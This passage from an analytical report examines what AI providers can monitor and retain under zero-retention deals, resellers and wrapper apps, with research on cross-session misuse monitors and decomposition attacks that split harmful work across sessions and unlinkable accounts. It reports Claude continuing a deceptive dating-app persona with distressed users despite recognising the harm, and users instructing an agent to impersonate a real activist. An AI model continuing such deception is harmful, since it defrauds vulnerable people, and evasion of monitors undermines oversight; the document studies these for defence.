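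Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is much rarer in the real world than in a benchmark. If the monitors' benchmark rates held for a million accounts with 100 persona networks among them, the better monitor would catch 96 of the networks but wrongly flag about 100,000 honest accounts.

*NEXUS* (2026) reports a sharper contrast for AI agents that use software tools. Without memory, its monitor caught none of 95 dangerous steps. When the monitor kept a running record of what the agent had accessed and which permissions it had gained, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 legitimate sessions. But the researchers wrote the test sessions themselves, and a monitor that wrongly flagged 11% of legitimate sessions would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms in only 25.

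ZDR doesn't have to prevent these gains. If the app sends the whole conversation with each request, the provider can check all of it and then delete it. This becomes difficult when the user opens a new session, because the provider has already deleted the earlier conversation.

### Experiments across sessions and accounts

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how far nine models would go along with two harmful projects across 1,080 runs. The projects succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task arrived in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when it was spread over separate sessions. Models refused less often when each session contained less of the project. Separate sessions made little difference for some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Isak and Dressman propose keeping a record of what each user has obtained over time, but they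 assume that the user stays on one account.

A monitor can miss the connection even when everything is stored. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared a monitor that judged one session at a time with one that read every message from all sessions in order. Both lost about half their ability to catch attacks when the evidence was visible only across sessions, even though the full record fitted comfortably within what the model could read at once. A third monitor, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments, held up better. The benchmark has only 54 scenarios in each of its two sets, and the judge models all came from one family. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a provider could solve the problem by ending ZDR and giving a month of logs to a language model.

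The study closest to the arithmetic of the Westhaven example is about model copying, in which attackers send a model large numbers of ordinary-looking queries and train their own model on the answers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests a detector that compares whole batches of queries with past honest traffic to see whether the mix of subjects and wording has shifted. When attackers sent 5% of the queries in a batch, the detector flagged 1.2% of batches of 100 queries and 74.4% of batches of 1,500, while false alarms stayed between 0% and 1.2%. The improvement came entirely from examining more queries together, since the individual queries were no more suspicious than before.

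To catch an operator who uses several accounts, the provider must also compare customers with each other. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a monitor that scores each request separately, then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When enough suspicion builds up in a group, a language model reads its most suspicious requests side by side. The researchers compared this monitor with one that read a single transcript at a time, using simulated traffic that contained hidden hacking campaigns.

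With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% of campaigns, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both with a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. Comparing accounts helped in both tests, but harmful conversations are probably much rarer in real traffic than in either test. If there were one persona network per 10,000 accounts and these rates applied to accounts, the new monitor would flag more than 200 honest customers for each network it caught.

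Brown and colleagues also had six people attack the monitor for two months. It flagged harmful requests more often as related material accumulated in other sessions, but extra length within one conversation stopped helping after roughly the first few thousand words. A provider can therefore expect only limited benefit from long requests alone. The design also relies on stored text, because the language model needs the earlier transcripts to read them together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier monitor of this general kind in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. It reduced misuse split across requests but often still missed it.

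A provider might group requests by meaning without knowing who sent them. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system to place requests that serve the same harmful purpose close together, even when they share few words. A second, untrained system guards against false alarms when honest users happen to share a topic. On a collection of 3.62 million requests, TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful purposes with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. If one account in 10,000 ran a persona network, even these rates would mean up to about 26 honest accounts flagged for each network caught. Human reviewers might handle that many if the provider let them read the text.

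Four months later, Bowen Sun, who led that work, reached a more pessimistic result with Zhao and other colleagues in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). They considered a provider that keeps every past request but cannot link some of the accounts. They proved that its records can be identical whether one person is combining the answers from several accounts or several strangers are each using their own, so no rule based on those records alone can distinguish the two cases. For example, if twelve unlinked accounts each ask for the persona of a port town resident who dislikes a toll, the requests may come from one consultant or from twelve participants in a writing workshop.

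The team also tested ten defences on 91 tasks, with 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of work. Each defence was allowed to block at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest users, including one that had an exact list of what each request contributed to each task. Defences could work when honest users' requests came in recognisable groups and attackers had only one try, but they lost that advantage when attackers could retry after being blocked.

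Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs another source of information or control, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones, or a say in how customers use the answers. The attackers they consider, such as hackers, can combine the answers in private, but the operator of a persona network has to publish the posts. An investigator can then search for those posts, as OpenAI did with the "Fish Food" tweets, if the company still has its model's answers.

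## What can a provider still see and keep under a zero-retention agreement?

Whether a company still has its model's answers depends on the customer's contract, the model and the cloud service that runs it. The terms also change quickly. In June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, could use Claude Fable 5 only if they let Amazon send their prompts and the answers to Anthropic. Anthropic would keep this content for 30 days, and people could review it. By 23 November, according to Amazon Web Services' *Data retention*, Amazon was keeping the content itself and sharing none of it with Anthropic.

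### OpenAI's approval process and exceptions

Under OpenAI's terms of 23 November 2026, a customer needs OpenAI's prior approval to use Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, and must accept additional requirements. An approved customer can apply either control to its whole organisation or to single projects, and can turn both off for a project. The copywriting company could have ZDR for its main app and ordinary 30-day logs for an experimental feature.

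During approval, OpenAI can ask what a customer does, but it vets the copywriting company, not the Westhaven consultant. The terms make the company responsible for its users' conduct, including the consultant's, and for any moderation or reporting that the law requires.

ZDR also doesn't cover every endpoint (the address on a provider's servers for a particular function). It covers ordinary text generation, but not stored conversations, uploaded files, batch jobs, fine-tuning jobs or hosted agents, and OpenAI may keep the data from these until the customer deletes it. If the copywriting company produced the consultant's posts in a batch job, the posts could stay on OpenAI's servers for months. But OpenAI keeps this data (application state) to carry out the customer's task, and it may not consider itself free to search a ZDR customer's batch files for fake townspeople.

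Some functions eligible for zero retention still store data briefly. When a customer requests a response in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for roughly ten minutes so the customer can collect it. OpenAI may also keep some of the model's intermediate calculations, encrypted, for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same opening text twice. Neither would help an investigator who received a tip a week later.

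OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review under every privacy setting, including ZDR. A provider can evidently promise zero retention and still reserve the right to keep one narrow class of content. A similar exception for persona networks would be hard to write, because a classifier would have to recognise the content from a single request.

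Under a provision called Safety Retention, OpenAI can also stop a specific customer from using ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring with particular models, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep any content its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. OpenAI still doesn't log the customer's other content.

Safety Retention would probably help little against the consultant. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, and the drafts from before the notice are already gone. If the customer runs the network itself, as the French advertising agency did, the notice also warns the operator. After the notice, OpenAI would keep only flagged requests, and the ferry mechanic's posts don't get flagged. The terms don't define severe risk, and a dozen invented opponents of a harbour toll may well not qualify.

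### Anthropic's two-year exception

Anthropic now calls its ordinary arrangement "Legacy ZDR". Under the terms of 4 December 2026, it approves each organisation separately and generally doesn't offer Legacy ZDR for its covered models, which carry the 30-day rule. Customers can still have it for other Claude models. The arrangement excludes the chat interfaces of Claude Teams and Claude Enterprise, as well as some API functions. For example, Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and data from its code-running tool for up to 30. Its systems don't always block ZDR customers from using these functions, so a company could send posts through the batch service and wrongly believe Anthropic had kept nothing.

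The exception for flagged content matters more. If Anthropic's automated trust and safety systems flag a chat or session, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, regardless of the customer's agreement. A request like the Malaysian operator's order for a million artificial views could therefore remain available long after an ordinary 30-day log had expired, while the consultant's requests would leave no text.

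Much therefore depends on what the classifier flags. If Anthropic trained one to flag all writing in the voices of many invented people, it would catch the consultant, but Anthropic would also store the game studio's scripts for up to two years despite the studio's ZDR agreement. Customers who had negotiated zero retention would probably object.

As of 2 September 2026, Anthropic's ZDR still did not cover classifier results. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, current in November 2026, adds that live classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, including traffic from customers with temporary ZDR access to covered models. The terms of 4 December don't specify whether people read the flagged content, although Anthropic would have little reason to keep it for two years if nobody could read it.

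### The same models on Amazon, Google and Microsoft

A customer can often reach the same model through a cloud company, which may then hold the content in place of the model's developer. AWS controls retention on Bedrock through a setting with several modes. As of 23 November 2026, "none" means that AWS stores no prompts or outputs, "default" applies the model's own retention rule, and "aws_review" lets AWS keep content for its staff to review when the model's developer requires it. If a model requires more retention than the customer's setting allows, AWS blocks the request.

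Bedrock's retention setting is the most retention the customer permits, and AWS may keep less. Claude Opus 4.8 and some other models can be used with the setting at "none", and AWS doesn't retain their content whichever mode the customer chooses. An operator who uses Opus 4.8 through Bedrock therefore gets zero retention without applying for it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic learn who wants ZDR when they grant it directly.

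Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the 4 November edition for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, AWS keeps traffic to OpenAI's proprietary models only if classifiers flag it. AWS keeps the flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and eligible customers can ask for full zero data retention. OpenAI's own service logs everything by default, so an ordinary prompt to the same model leaves a 30-day record there but none on Bedrock. For Claude Fable models, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its employees may read what the classifiers flag. Anthropic's investigators, who compared the Kenyan operator's sessions, don't receive this traffic.

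AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as it stood on 3 June 2026, described a fully automated system with no human review. AWS used classifier results to find recurring behaviour, and it could share those results, but not the content, with the models' developers. The later November edition contains no such passage. Without these results, a developer whose model runs on Bedrock would be even less likely to notice that one customer kept triggering its classifiers.

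What Google Cloud can see and keep depends largely on the customer's contract. Under its terms of 23 November 2026, classifiers check the use of Google's ordinary models, and if they detect suspicious activity, Google may log the prompts for up to 90 days and let authorised employees read them. This applies only to customers on the standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. In August, Google Cloud also let other customers request an exemption through a form, but the November terms for these models no longer mention that option.

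For these ordinary models, Google provides for logging prompts but doesn't mention logging responses. An investigator would need the responses to match them to posts, as OpenAI did with the "Fish Food" tweets.

By default, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days for other companies' most capable models, which it designates "Advanced AI". These are Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families. As of August 2026, Google Cloud did not log prompts by default for other outside developers' models.

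Zero data retention is possible for some Advanced AI models if the developer agrees. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, as of 29 November 2026, Google's account team passes a customer's request to OpenAI, and an existing approval for OpenAI's own service doesn't count. OpenAI therefore decides which customers can avoid logging on Google's service, although it doesn't hold the logs.

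The public terms can also conflict. Google's terms of 23 November require customers of Claude Fable 5 to share the logged data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Under Anthropic's terms of 4 December, the retained data stays within the cloud company's environment. One of the two may be out of date, but a customer would have to ask to find out whose staff could see its prompts.

The term "zero data retention" (ZDR) can cover arrangements in which prompts and responses are stored. Google has a separate category for its own "Frontier Models", which on 23 November contained only a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google may keep searchable logs of this model's prompts and responses inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days. It considers the logs consistent with ZDR for customers with a Master Agreement, because they stay in that environment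 and no person reviews them.

Microsoft has apparently reduced its default logging. The September 2024 version of its *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes storing all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. Microsoft's terms as of 1 May 2026 describe a sample of this material that its systems may select for review after detecting signs of abuse. If Microsoft now stores only what it selects for human review, an investigator will have little to search even when a customer uses ordinary settings.

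Microsoft's reviewers also retrieve prompts one at a time by request number, which works when they are checking something the system has flagged. An employee following up a tip about a persona, such as a retired ferry mechanic, would need to search the text of many customers' requests, but Microsoft keeps each customer's data logically separate.

A customer can avoid human review altogether only with approval for modified abuse monitoring. As of 11 June 2026, Microsoft offered this only to customers and partners that were managed by its account teams or belonged to an eligible programme, and it could apply stricter criteria to some advanced models. Claude follows other rules on Microsoft Foundry, the company's AI platform, because Anthropic operates the model there and handles the data. Microsoft advertises zero data retention for sensitive work with Claude. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft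 Foundry* states that when Claude runs on Microsoft's infrastructure, content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems stays on that infrastructure, but Anthropic reviews it.

### Four questions about each setting

The table leaves out suspected child abuse images, which OpenAI and AWS may keep and review under any setting. "Unclear" means the published terms don't settle the question.

| Setting | Terms as of | Scanned live? | Classifier result kept? | Flagged content kept? | Can a person read it? |
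|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | 23 Nov 2026 | Yes | Yes, usually up to 30 days | Yes, along with all other content, usually up to 30 days | Yes |
| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR | 23 Nov 2026 | Yes | Probably, since the exclusion covers only customer content | No | No |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | 23 Nov 2026 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, ZDR, models that are not covered models | 4 Dec 2026 (classifier results: 2 Sept) | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to two years | Probably |
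| AWS, Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | 23 Nov 2026 | Possibly | Unclear | No | No |
| AWS, OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock, default | 4 Nov 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Yes, up to 30 days | No |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models, online terms | 23 Nov 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Prompts, up to 90 days | Yes |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models, Master Agreement | 23 Nov 2026 | Yes | Unclear | No, by default | No, by default |
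| Google Cloud, OpenAI flagship models with ZDR | 29 Nov 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models, default | 1 May 2026 | Yes | Probably | A sample may be | Yes, if automated review is not enough |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models, modified abuse monitoring | 1 May 2026 | Yes | Probably, since Microsoft acts on recurring abuse | No | No |

The outcome for the consultant is much the same in most rows of the table. Where a company keeps only flagged content, it makes little difference whether it keeps it for 30 days or two years, because none of the consultant's requests is likely to be flagged. Only OpenAI's default setting would reliably preserve the twelve biographies.

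### What account metadata can show

Every provider still keeps some account metadata under zero data retention (ZDR) because it has to bill customers. Google Cloud still records response times and the number of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Under Microsoft's terms as of April 2026, Microsoft gives Anthropic the contact information, transaction details and usage volume of customers who use Claude models on Foundry.

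A provider could notice a routine from token counts, without any text. The Kenyan operator's requests for exactly fifty tweets would have produced answers of similar length each time, and the Bangladeshi operator's packages of headlines and stories would have been about as regular. But a shop that requests fifty product descriptions every morning would produce the same kind of pattern.

Payment details and network addresses are more useful for linking accounts. If the 29 Bangladeshi accounts had shared a bank card, the provider could have treated them as one account and combined whatever weak evidence it had about each. But a shared card identifies only a common payer, and honest companies often hold several accounts, such as one for each client. An operator can also use a different card for each account.

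Timing could help check a tip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a social media company sends the provider the times of forty posts that the fake residents of Westhaven published in one week, and that one account sent the provider fifty requests that same week. If both posts and requests fall at random within sixteen waking hours a day, each post has at most about a 7% chance of appearing within ten minutes after one of those requests, so about three of the forty would do so by coincidence. If thirty did, the provider would have good reason to look at the account.

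Matching request times to post times works only if the consultant has a direct account and publishes soon after drafting. An operator who schedules posts for the following week defeats it, even unintentionally. The consultant in the example uses the copywriting app, which might send the provider a request every four seconds. Any post on the internet would then closely follow some request from the app, so the timing of the consultant's forty posts would not link them to it.

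Metadata occasionally contains words. OpenAI counts support requests as system data, so an operator who asks for technical help may describe the project there. OpenAI also includes structured output schemas, which are templates that list the labelled fields a model should fill in. A program that produces fake residents might use fields called "name", "age", "home town" and "complaint about toll". Such a template would be a better clue than any token count, although a game studio might also use the first three fields. Anthropic caches these templates for up to 24 hours after their last use, which would be too short for most investigations.

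Apart from such fragments, account metadata cannot show what the personas say. The records would look the same for a campaign against the toll, a campaign for it, or a novel about it.

### How a location requirement can reduce monitoring

Some customers need their data to stay in a particular country or region, an arrangement called data residency. As of 23 November 2026, a customer that wants OpenAI to store its content outside the United States must first get approval for restricted abuse monitoring and sign an amendment on retention. In eight of the nine such regions OpenAI offers, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, the customer must have either Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. In the ninth, Europe, the customer may instead use Safety Retention or the encrypted logs that OpenAI's staff normally cannot read.

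Suppose the copywriting company signs up a Canadian hospital that insists on storage in Canada. The company doesn't object to 30-day logs, but it has to give them up to use the Canadian region. If it runs its whole app in one project, OpenAI stops logging the content of every user's requests, including the consultant's requests for political posts, even though nobody involved asked for less monitoring of those posts.

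OpenAI doesn't explain the rule in its terms. It may keep its abuse-monitoring logs in the United States, in which case logging a Canadian customer's prompts would break its promise about where data is kept. That promise doesn't cover system data, so OpenAI can still process billing and usage records elsewhere.

Other companies keep logs while still storing them in the required region. Microsoft maintains a separate abuse-monitoring store in each geography where it offers the models, and its reviewers for the European Economic Area work there. Google Cloud stores flagged prompts for its own ordinary models in the region the customer chose. Separate stores make it harder to compare accounts across regions, so an operator with one account in Europe and another in Japan might still escape notice.

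OpenAI's terms don't include the number of customers whose ordinary logging is turned off in this way. The approval requirement and the price presumably keep that number low. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional endpoints with eligible models released since 5 March 2026. An operator is unlikely to seek approval and pay more just to avoid a log, but if an app's maker already has this arrangement, the app's users get the same reduced monitoring without asking for it.

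## What do resellers and wrapper applications hide?

The copywriting company knows who the Westhaven consultant is, but the provider knows only the copywriting company. Several other kinds of business can also stand between a person and a model. They differ in how much they know about their users, and some operate without the provider's permission.

### Four routes to a model

An authorised cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, sells access to a model with the developer's agreement. A wrapper application, such as the copywriting app, passes its users' requests to another company's model. A routing service, such as OpenRouter, gives its customers a single connection to many companies' models. An unauthorised reseller sells access that the provider has forbidden it to sell.

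Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call unauthorised resellers "shadow APIs". They used the term only for services that sold access under their own credentials, served regions that the provider had closed, and didn't publicly document how requests reached the model. They found 17 such services. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

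| Arrangement | Who knows the end user | Who can keep content | Whom the provider can ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised cloud platform | The cloud company knows its customer. If the customer runs an app, only the customer knows the app's users. | The customer, plus the cloud company or the model's developer, depending on the model's terms | The cloud customer, though the developer may need the cloud company's help |
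| Wrapper application | The app's maker | The app's maker, and the provider unless it has agreed to ZDR | The maker's whole account, or one end user if the maker sends an identifier |
| Routing service | The app's maker, if an app uses the service. The service itself may know only the maker. | The app's maker, the routing service and every provider that answers a request | One customer or end user if the service passes on an identifier, otherwise the service's own account |
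| Unauthorised reseller | The reseller, if anyone | The reseller, any other intermediary and the provider | The accounts the reseller is using at the time |

Banning a reseller's account may also penalise the wrong party. Anthropic warns that when someone uses another organisation's credentials, the activity appears to come from the credentials' legitimate owner.

One request can pass through several of these businesses. The copywriting company might buy access from a routing service, which might send the request to a model on a cloud platform. Three companies would then handle the post about the ferry mechanic, or four if the model's developer also received it.

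### Mixed users and scattered operators

A provider that treats each account as one person can mistake many people's requests for one person's, or fail to connect one person's requests across accounts.

Suppose the copywriting app has 5,000 users, who each send about 40 requests a month, while the consultant sends 76. The consultant then sends about one in 2,600 of the requests made under the company's key, so a score for the whole account would mostly reflect the other users. If the provider became suspicious anyway and closed the account, it would cut off 4,999 people who had nothing to do with the harbour toll.

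Anthropic found an extreme example while investigating biological research. A reseller's relay that looked like one new account carried tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. An investigator who assumed that all the messages came from one person would have combined the activity of unrelated customers into one confusing profile.

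The Bangladeshi operator with 29 accounts illustrates the opposite problem, and a large reseller can cause both at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts simultaneously and mixed requests from companies trying to copy Claude's abilities with requests from unrelated customers. If a network of that size sent each request through an account chosen at random, the consultant's 76 requests would have about an 87% chance of all arriving from different accounts. Each would then be mixed with other customers' requests, and the provider could not compare any two of them within a single account.

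Anthropic could still find some of these networks because their accounts shared payment methods, network addresses or timing. But such metadata shows only that the accounts belong to a reseller. A provider needs other evidence to learn which of the reseller's customers is creating fake local residents.

Many of those customers are doing ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues found 187 research papers that used the 17 services, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some of the models aren't officially available. A provider may be entitled to ban all of this traffic, but using a reseller isn't strong evidence of a persona network.

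### A dating service with 4,700 invented people

An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write the messages for most of the profiles on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The conversations came to about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person.

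This persona network was designed to take money from individuals, who believed they were meeting different people and bought in-app coins to keep talking. Roughly a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. The studio paid these workers for each message, video call and social media follow, and used them mainly to reassure anyone who doubted that the app was genuine. Another company's model suggested three replies at a time to these workers, who tapped one to send.

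The studio's standing instructions told Claude never to reveal that a persona was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. But Anthropic judged that they read like the instructions for an ordinary roleplay or companion app, where the model is also supposed to stay in character. No exchange showed that the customer had been deceived about who was writing, or how the studio made its money. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in persona.

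A provider could have stored all 2.36 million messages and still struggled to identify the fraud, because an honest companion app would also send the same instructions thousands of times and produce many affectionate messages. The clearest evidence of deception was in the advertising and the studio's software. The software generated fake likes and visitors, played recorded "video" when no real worker was available, and tracked which customers had begun to suspect a bot.

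The studio obtained its access through resellers in China. Anthropic says it often disrupts accounts linked to such networks through general checks for account abuse, which don't depend on recognising a particular scam. In this case it banned a group of throwaway organisations and the accounts of the studio's employees. It also shared its findings with other AI companies, whose models had supplied the suggested replies and profile pictures.

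### Separate accounts, one shared agent

The Iranian exile group that kept shared instructions for an AI agent was aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK). Its members shared no account infrastructure and showed no signs of coordination. They worked through a Claude-based agent platform called Viktor, which gave each workspace its own long-term memory files. Anthropic found that at least four of them worked for official media outlets of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the MEK's political front.

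The members used the agent to impersonate a real activist. They had it read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn their style, told it in Persian that it was now the activist, and used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that AI was involved. The group then analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to write psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history.

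The group also created AI-generated presenters, who spoke Persian and looked like average Iranians, to promote a political plan by the council's president, Maryam Rajavi. An automated system coordinated when networks of Instagram accounts posted. The accounts' first posts avoided naming the movement so that readers would take them for neutral news.

Anthropic's evidence of coordination came largely from what the members wrote and stored. All the workspaces followed the same playbook, and one member had loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into the agent's memory as "strategic base data" for others to reuse. The members sent work to a committee for approval and repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract". Anthropic thought the work was probably directed centrally, though it couldn't verify how much control the leadership had.

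A provider with only account metadata would probably have seen what looked like several unrelated customers. The agent platform's operator could have compared the workspaces more easily, even if the provider kept nothing, because the platform had to keep the memory files for the agent to work.

### Who else keeps the conversations

A ZDR agreement covers only the provider's copy of a conversation. Anthropic reports that resellers often save their users' exchanges with American models without the users' knowledge or consent, and that some sell these records to companies developing rival models.

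SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained a model on transcripts of this kind that it bought from data vendors. The transcripts came from people who had used Claude through intermediaries such as third-party apps and routing services. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, set up its own reseller through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax created the reseller to collect training data.

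Some people didn't know they were using Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. One customer, an engineer working for a large state-owned company, had unknowingly sent internal code and working passwords from several Chinese firms to Anthropic.

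An operator who chooses a reseller for secrecy may therefore leave a more lasting record than one who goes directly to the provider. If the consultant used a reseller, it could keep the twelve biographies for years and sell them, even if the provider deleted its copy at once. The record is unlikely to help anyone investigating Westhaven, because the buyers want training data and have no reason to look for fake residents in it.

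A reseller may also supply a different model from the one it advertises. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to "Claude" and secretly sent the requests to another model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 connections from three resellers by asking carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed the test, and three more differed substantially from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google, but only about 37% through the three resellers.

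The method can't prove which model produced an answer, and three resellers may not represent the rest. The results still matter to an investigator who finds a persona network and learns that its operator paid for a particular company's model. That company may have no record of the posts because it never received the requests.

### Identifiers for end users

An honest app can undo much of the mixing of users by sending a user identifier with each request. Anthropic's API has an optional field for this called "user_id", which is equivalent to OpenAI's safety identifier. Anthropic asks developers to fill it with a random ID, a hash or another opaque value, and to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. Anthropic may use the value to help detect abuse.

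A hash is a string calculated from another piece of text. The same text always produces the same hash, but recovering the text from the hash is impractical. If the copywriting app hashes the consultant's email address, the provider receives the same string with all 76 requests and can count them as one person's without learning who that person is.

Hashing doesn't make the consultant completely anonymous. Anyone who already has the email address can hash it and look for a match, unless the app adds a secret value before hashing or replaces the hash with a random number. This weakens privacy, but it could help an investigator whose tip included an email address.

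Routing services can pass identifiers along. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, Vercel forwards the same identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, using each company's own field. If one provider fails, Vercel includes the identifier when it sends the request to another. If the consultant's app used Vercel to get the biographies from one provider and the posts from another, both providers would receive the same identifier. They could then connect the two halves of the work if they were willing to exchange identifiers.

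OpenRouter hashes the user identifier an app supplies together with other information before sending the result to the provider. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* warns that if an app supplies no identifier, all its users share one identity, and a provider's block on one of them can affect the app's entire account. This gives an honest developer a practical reason to give each user a separate identifier.

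The identifier can fail to link requests from the same person. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID, which will usually change when the visitor returns. Developers also have to add the identifier separately for each of OpenAI's APIs. If the copywriting company added it to text requests but forgot image requests, OpenAI couldn't use it to connect twelve biographies with their twelve portraits.

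When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its rules, it can block that user's identifier without blocking the app's other users. OpenAI says it currently does this for risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so the consultant is unlikely to be blocked this way. OpenAI can't reverse a block on an individual identifier, which would be a harsh penalty for a novelist if it extended the system to persona networks.

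The provider has no direct way to confirm that an identifier stands for a real person. An operator who also made the app can leave the identifier field empty or invent thousands of end users. A provider might notice that every supposed user of an app sent exactly one request, but a legitimate app that doesn't require a login could produce the same pattern.

Even an accurate identifier can point to the victims instead of the operator. The dating apps' end users were the 25,000 customers who typed messages to the personas. If the studio had followed the instructions for identifiers, it would have given Anthropic a separate label for each of these customers, but no label that identified the studio.

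### What providers ask of applications

An app's maker knows its users and may keep their drafts, so providers ask it to help police misuse. In its general safety advice, OpenAI says users should normally have to register and log in, and that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. It also tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. An organisation with repeated violations can lose all access.

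Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* recommends that developers store an ID with each request so they can find the offending content later. It also suggests that they consider warning, slowing down or suspending users who repeatedly break the rules. Its most demanding suggestion is a team to review prompts that an automated check has flagged. Anthropic presents these measures as strategies to consider, but it can suspend a customer whose service violates its terms.

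Stored request IDs are particularly useful under ZDR. If the provider reports that a request broke the rules, the app's maker can use the ID to look up text that the provider no longer has. The report may include little else. OpenAI's *Safety* describes alerts for possible problems such as unintended data transfers or destructive actions. Each alert includes a request ID, but the reason field is blank for requests made under ZDR. OpenAI makes a fuller explanation temporarily available for some of these alerts.

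These alerts wouldn't cover the consultant's posts, so the copywriting company would have to decide on its own to look for the fake residents, even though the consultant was a paying customer who had caused it no trouble. It could compare only its own users' drafts. If the consultant used a rival app to write as six of the residents, each company would have drafts from only half of the network, and neither would have a reason to contact the other.

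### Identity checks and ZDR for clients of clients

Providers also verify the identity of some account holders. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. At the time, it did this in only a few situations, when an account's activity had raised concerns. Anthropic has since said that signs of unauthorised resale can trigger a check and that it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because operators of fraudulent accounts most often exploited those programmes.

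Checks like these make a banned account more expensive to replace, and they can reveal that two accounts belong to the same person. Bowen Sun and colleagues concluded that providers would need such controls where stored requests alone can't link an operator's accounts. But an operator may be who it claims to be. The French advertising agency and the Istanbul technology company were real businesses, and either could probably have produced genuine documents.

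A check on the account holder also doesn't cover the people further down the chain, which matters more when a product passes ZDR on to its own clients. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, points out that when an application uses a provider's API, its maker controls how long the provider keeps data. A law firm that wants ZDR for its clients' secrets therefore depends on the maker to arrange it. The consultant may also benefit from an agreement that the maker arranged for the law firm.

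For its covered models, Anthropic offers some customers temporary ZDR for their "own internal business applications", which doesn't seem to cover a copywriting app open to the public. However, certain products built on Claude may also offer ZDR to their own eligible business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic, which is working to include more products. An advertising agency could then have ZDR through a writing product without an Anthropic account. How well anyone had vetted the agency would depend on those terms and on how carefully the product's maker applied them. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it.

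In one case that Anthropic has published, an intermediary platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and used a ZDR service to hide the content of their requests. In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform. The operator regained access within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through ZDR partners.

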